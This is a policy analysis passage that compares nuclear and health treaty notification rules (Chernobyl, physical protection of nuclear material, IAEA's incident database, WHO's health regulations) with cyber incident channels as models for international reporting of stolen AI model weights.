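Nuclear accidents and epidemics once posed much the same problem as a secret theft of model weights. The state where something had gone wrong knew first and had reasons to keep quiet, and its neighbours could be harmed before they heard about it. Governments responded with treaties that oblige them to warn each other, whereas the UN's cyber norms are voluntary. One of these treaties covers the theft of dangerous material, so it is probably the closest thing in international law to a rule on stolen weights.

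### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, set off a radiation alarm, and Swedish experts concluded that the contamination had come from the Soviet Union. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion.

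Five months later, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a treaty on early warning. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies when an accident has released radioactive material or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another state. The state responsible must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that may be physically affected, even if nobody has fallen ill and the material is still inside the plant.

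The notifying state must promptly follow its first notice with fuller information. The convention lists eight items, including the cause, the composition and quantity of the release, the weather forecast and any protective measures. The state also sends updates at suitable intervals and, as far as reasonably practicable, answers questions from affected states. Recipients may use this information without restriction unless the sender gave it in confidence. The IAEA passes the first notice to all parties and all its members, and keeps a list of contact points that must be reachable at all times.

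A notice about stolen weights could use a similar list, with a description of what the model can do in place of the general characteristics of the radioactive release. Neither NIS2 nor the American state laws require such a description.

The convention relies on the responsible state to come forward. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe measured ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, in the air. The IAEA asked its members whether they knew of a source, and none reported one. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, but Russia denied the plant was responsible. The concentrations over Europe were too low to endanger health, so a government could have argued that the duty to notify didn't apply. A party can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out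 of both when it joins.

### The duty to report stolen nuclear material

The amended text in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005) requires a state to take appropriate steps to inform other states "which appear to it to be concerned" of any theft of nuclear material, as soon as possible. The duty also covers credible threats of theft, and it applies even if the state doesn't know who the thief is or what he wants and nobody has been harmed. The states concerned then exchange information to recover the material and protect any other material under threat.

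The amendment added a rule on sabotage and has been in force since May 2016, according to the IAEA's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*. A state that learns of a credible threat of sabotage to a nuclear facility in another country must decide on appropriate steps to inform that country as soon as possible. A similar rule for AI would matter if, for example, an American intelligence agency learned of a plan to steal model weights from a developer in Paris.

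These duties have wide exceptions. A state need not provide information if doing so would violate its national law, or jeopardise its security or the protection of nuclear material. The convention also excludes material that a state uses or keeps for military purposes. A government whose army used a frontier model could invoke equivalent exceptions after almost any theft of the model's weights. A state also decides for itself which other states "appear" to be concerned, which gives it about as much freedom as an EU authority has when deciding which member states are affected.

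The convention also grades nuclear material by type, quantity and enrichment. Two kilograms of separated plutonium belong to the highest category. A foreign official who learns the type and quantity of stolen material can therefore roughly judge the danger, but could infer much less from the size of a stolen weight file. California's threshold of 10^26 training operations is a rough substitute, but two models above it can differ greatly in how well they find software flaws.

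### What a voluntary database achieves

The IAEA also runs a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material has escaped official control. The database began in 1995, after the first documented cases of nuclear smuggling. The IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023) explain that participating states report voluntarily. The IAEA encourages them to report within 24 hours, but they rarely do. Their contact points may first need to collect facts from police, customs and regulators, and get permission to send them.

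The guidelines state that the database is not an alert system. The IAEA has a separate secure website for emergencies, where contact points on duty around the clock can exchange urgent information.

The database's reporting form would suit a weight breach better than its speed would. The form has two parts. The first gives basic facts such as the date, place, type of incident, material involved, and whether anyone has recovered it. The second describes what happened. The reporting state can withhold the second part from other governments, and international organisations never receive it. A state can also classify an incident as having "undetermined intent", so it doesn't have to identify the thief before it reports.

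Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) counts 4,626 incidents that states reported from 1993 to 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts. Almost 55% of those thefts, about 400, happened during transport, and the material is still missing in more than 59% of the transport cases, or roughly 240. Most of the 4,626 incidents were probably not sinister. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) counts 359, or nearly 8%, that were likely to involve trafficking or malicious use, and many thieves may simply want scrap metal.

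In 2025 only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything. They reported 236 incidents, up from 147 the year before, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of older cases. The other 111 states may have had nothing to report or may have chosen not to report, and because the database is voluntary, its records don't show which. According to the IAEA, incidents involving the most worrying kinds of nuclear material have fallen significantly over two decades. Better physical security may explain this decline just as well as better reporting does.

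AI developers could learn a lot about how weight thefts happen from a database like this, but it would be a poor way to warn anyone about a theft that had just happened.

### How the health rules decide what to report

World Health Organization (WHO) members adopted the International Health Regulations, which are binding rules on reporting disease, in 1969. The first version covered six diseases, and later amendments cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). A short list is easy to apply but doesn't cover new diseases, such as SARS in 2002. The current regulations, adopted in 2005, cover any event that may become an international health emergency. They have 196 state parties, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025).

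The list didn't disappear entirely. The amended text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) still requires a report on any case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. For other diseases, and for events with an unknown cause, national officials answer four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
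2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO. The guidance on the first question says that an event can be a significant risk "even if no or very few human cases have yet been identified". An official can therefore report a dangerous laboratory leak before anyone is ill.

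The state has 24 hours to notify, but the period starts only when officials have assessed the event. The regulations separately expect national authorities to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. A compilation by WHO (2023) shows that several governments, including the US, India and Russia, proposed adding a 48-hour limit on assessment to the duty to notify during negotiations on the latest amendments, but the adopted article has no such limit. In Britain, the *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* calls for notice within 24 hours of the assessment and after the health ministry has approved it. A slow assessment can therefore delay the notice, much as it can under NIS2.

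### When WHO hears a rumour

WHO can assess reports from doctors, journalists or other countries without waiting for the government concerned, and ask that government to confirm or deny them. The government then has 24 hours to send an initial reply and whatever information is available. If the government turns down WHO's offer to help assess the danger, WHO should tell other states what it knows when the risk is large enough to justify doing so.

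A government that reports voluntarily gets some protection in return. WHO generally does not share the government's notification with other states until, for example, WHO has declared an emergency or confirmed international spread, or there is evidence that control measures are unlikely to work. This protection matters because prompt reporting can harm the reporting country. In November 2021 South African scientists and officials quickly announced the omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa.

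The latest amendments took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. Besides creating a higher alarm level, the "pandemic emergency", they changed several rules on notices:

- Unexplained clusters of severe respiratory disease now explicitly go through the four questions.
- A state that lacks the facts to answer the questions "should" keep WHO advised, where previously it "may" have done so.
- WHO "should" share information about a serious risk if a state refuses its help, where previously it "may" have done so.
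- Every party needs a national authority that coordinates how it carries out the regulations.

The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 (Reuters, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025). Policy Circle counts eleven rejections in all. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, considers the rejections misguided and says the other governments acted mainly to assert national sovereignty over health security. The US had already given notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO. These decisions suggest that the US, which has most of the leading AI developers, is unlikely to sponsor a similar treaty on stolen models.

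### How long health notices take

*Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) is one of the few attempts to measure delays in discovering and reporting outbreaks. It covers outbreaks that WHO verified between 1996 and 2009 and reconstructs when each one began, was discovered and was first reported publicly. Over that period, the median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from 29.5 days to 13.5, and the median time from the start to the first public report fell from 40 days to 19.

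The improvement can't be credited to the health rules alone, because the current regulations applied only from June 2007 and the internet spread rapidly in the same period. The study also measured public reports, which may come before or after the official notice to WHO, and left out outbreaks that WHO never verified. Still, most of the remaining delay in 2009 came before anyone discovered the outbreak, and a 24-hour rule can't shorten that delay. OpenAI's late report to Australia had a similar cause.

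WHO used its power to question governments at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, its office in China noticed a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. WHO asked the Chinese government about it on 1 January and received information on 44 patients on 3 January, about a day later than the regulations allow. WHO would probably have waited longer if it had been unable to ask, but the usefulness of a reply depends on what the government chooses to include.

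The four arrangements compare as follows:

| Question | Early-notification convention | Physical-protection convention | IAEA database | Health regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a notice? | An actual or likely release that may cross a border | Theft, or a credible threat of it | Loss, theft, smuggling or discovery of material | A listed disease, or two yeses to four questions |
| Who tells whom? | The responsible state tells the IAEA and states at risk | A state tells others that seem concerned | A state tells the IAEA, which tells participants | A state tells WHO |
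| How fast? | "Forthwith" | "As soon as possible" | A 24-hour target, rarely met | 24 hours after assessment |
| What does it contain, and who may see it? | Cause, release and forecast; mostly open | No fixed list; the sender can require secrecy | Basic facts, plus an account the sender can restrict | Cases, test results and source; confidential at first |
| What can the recipient do? | Shelter people, check food | Search for the material, guard its own | Mainly learn from past cases | Test travellers, prepare hospitals |

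### The example breach under nuclear and health rules

None of these arrangements was written for stolen software. The health regulations come closest, because their definition of an event includes "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". The theft of a model that could help somebody make a pathogen arguably fits that definition, but WHO would be stretching it, and a health ministry would probably not know about the theft. It is more useful to suppose that governments had adopted equivalent rules for model weights.

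Rules like those of the early-notification convention might require both Ireland and the US to give notice, because the convention covers a state's own facilities and those of companies under its jurisdiction. The developer finds the theft on day 10 and calls the FBI. The US notifies a central agency on day 11, and the agency immediately tells every member, including Nigeria and Peru. A description of the model follows within a few days, and Peru can ask what it means for its hospitals.

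That timetable assumes that the developer reports the theft to its government. The convention binds governments, which normally require nuclear operators to report accidents as a condition of their licences. AI developers have no such licence. Unless a national law required them to report thefts, the US could comply fully with the treaty and still notify no one, because it would not know that a theft had happened.

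A theft rule like the one for plutonium would also be triggered on day 10. The US would probably count Ireland and the country with the receiving server as "concerned", and perhaps Britain, which has its own frontier developers. It could easily leave out Nigeria and Peru. It could also decide that any notice would jeopardise its security, and tell nobody.

Under the health model, the main duty would fall on Ireland, because the theft happened there. If the developer reported under NIS2 and mentioned the model in its early warning on day 11, Irish officials would be expected to finish their assessment by day 13 and notify the central body by day 14. They wouldn't have to decide whether the model was dangerous. The theft of a frontier model's weights is unusual and the copy has already left the country, so two of the four answers are yes, which is enough to require notification. By the same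 reasoning, the theft of a weak model would also have to be reported, which suggests that a version for AI should always require officials to consider the model's abilities.

If the developer didn't report the theft to Ireland, the central body might hear of it from the US or from a worried employee. It could then ask the Irish government, which would have to reply within a day. The Irish government might first learn from this request that a theft had happened on its territory.

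### The case for nuclear or health rules

Several proposals for AI borrow from these fields, including Ortega's for an incident agency. Gomez and colleagues' rule of immediately escalating any exfiltration of weights works much like the list of diseases that states must always report. OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, although they were thinking mainly of inspections rather than theft notifications.

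The best reason to follow the nuclear and health notification rules is that they bind governments. After a weight theft, a foreign ministry may want to warn other countries while an intelligence service wants to wait. If notification is voluntary, the intelligence service can win by pointing out that nothing requires a notice, whereas under a treaty it has to find an exception and defend it. A duty also makes sending a notice less embarrassing, since the state is only doing what every other state has promised to do.

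Nuclear and health rules can also require notice before anyone is harmed. They can apply to a likely release of radiation, the theft of a kilogram of plutonium, or a dangerous virus with no known patients. California's law would require notice of stolen weights only after an injury or a death. Governments that accept early warnings about plutonium can't easily claim that early warnings are unworkable in principle.

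A central body solves two more problems. It can notify every country, so the sender doesn't have to work out which of nearly 200 a stolen model might harm. It can also ask governments about rumours. A CSIRT that hears that an American developer has lost its weights can telephone a colleague, but the colleague doesn't have to answer, whereas governments must answer WHO by a deadline. Arnold and Llerena want American agencies to have a similar power to question companies. The two powers would work well together, since a government can't answer an international body about a theft if it can't get answers from the developer.

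A treaty on reporting stolen weights would be hard to get. Governments agreed on the early-notification convention within five months of Chernobyl, but radioactive rain had just fallen on many of their countries. The latest health amendments took almost two and a half years from the first American proposals in January 2022 to adoption, and more than another year to take effect. By then the US had rejected them. A treaty on weights would need American and Chinese support to be much use, and there has been no AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl to push governments to agree.

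### The case for the cyber channels

The cyber channels have the advantage of starting with the company. In a weight breach, the developer is often the only witness, and it usually has no inspector overseeing it. CSIRTs are used to taking calls from nervous companies, advising them and keeping their names confidential. Private companies also run many nuclear plants and hospitals, so the difference is one of degree, but those companies have been regulated for decades and their staff know which official to call. An AI developer is more likely to know its security contacts than to know an office created by a new treaty.

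An exact location and a full account of the cause help everybody after a reactor accident, but after a break-in they can also help the intruder, so security teams label their notices and limit who receives them. The physical-protection convention also protects confidential information, but it expects governments to cooperate through diplomatic and other agreed channels, which are too slow for sending a server address that may be useless within hours.

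Staged reporting is a weaker argument for the cyber model, because the nuclear and health rules also expect a quick first notice followed by updates. NIS2 does improve on "appropriate intervals" by setting fixed deadlines for the follow-up, and governments could copy those deadlines into any treaty.

The working practice of the cyber channels is harder to copy. Incident response teams exchange traces of attacks every working day, so they know which of their counterparts answer at night, are careless with secrets or exaggerate. Nuclear contact points hold exercises and keep a telephone staffed, but serious accidents are so rare that a country's officials may never send a real notice in their careers. A channel for serious weight thefts would probably be used just as rarely. If it shared staff with the incident response teams, the people at both ends would at least know each other.

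Daily contact also has limits. The EU's teams work together constantly, yet none of the states affected by the 2025 airport attack formally notified the others. A team that handles thousands of ordinary intrusions might give a weight theft no special priority unless someone explained what was in the stolen file.

### Plutonium, viruses and files

Part of the disagreement comes down to how much a set of weights resembles plutonium or a virus.

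| Question | Nuclear material | Pathogen | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the owner notice a theft? | A stocktake comes up short | A sample is missing or somebody falls ill | Only from access and transfer records |
| How can other countries detect it? | Radiation detectors | Patients and laboratory tests | Hardly at all until someone uses the model |
| Can it multiply? | No | Yes, by infection | Yes, at almost no cost |
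| Can the authorities recover it? | Sometimes | No, but they may contain an outbreak | Only if they find every copy |
| When does the danger fade? | After months for some sources, millennia for others | When people are immune or the outbreak ends | When models anyone can download catch up |

The main purpose of much nuclear reporting is to recover lost or stolen material. *Combating illicit trafficking of radioactive materials for 25 years*, by East and Siewert, presents the IAEA database as a way to improve the chances of finding it. The figures on thefts during transport show how often recovery fails, even with objects that exist in one place and can set off an alarm. Stolen weights are even less likely to be recovered, so the main reason to notify other countries would be to help them protect themselves.

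The low visibility of model theft is a more serious obstacle to a treaty. The Soviet Union couldn't hide Chernobyl because Swedish instruments detected it, and WHO could question China because news of sick people reached the internet. Both systems work partly because governments expect others to find out if they stay silent. A government that concealed the theft of a model could reasonably expect it to stay hidden, perhaps permanently. Some information could still come from employees, criminals who advertise the model, cloud companies that notice suspicious customers, and foreign intelligence services. But a body with WHO's power to follow up rumours would have fewer to investigate, and it couldn't use medical examinations to check them.

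Stolen model weights are more like a virus than like plutonium, since one copy can become a thousand. But a virus spreads whether or not anyone wants it to, while the thief can decide whether to share the weights. A foreign intelligence service that stole a model for its own use would have good reason to guard its copy, and the model might never reach a criminal. The health rules can treat movement across a border as a sign that an outbreak is growing, but the movement of weights across a border shows only where one copy went.

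Health notification is also a poor guide to sharing samples. When a new disease appears, laboratories abroad want the virus or at least its genetic sequence so that they can develop tests and vaccines. Governments preparing for a stolen model would want to examine it too, but a full sample would be a complete copy of the model. Sending the weights to fifty governments would create fifty more places to steal them from. The developer could instead let foreign experts question the model on its own servers, under supervision and with dangerous answers restricted to people who need them. A Nigerian team could then find out which flaws the model detects in the software that Nigerian hospitals use.
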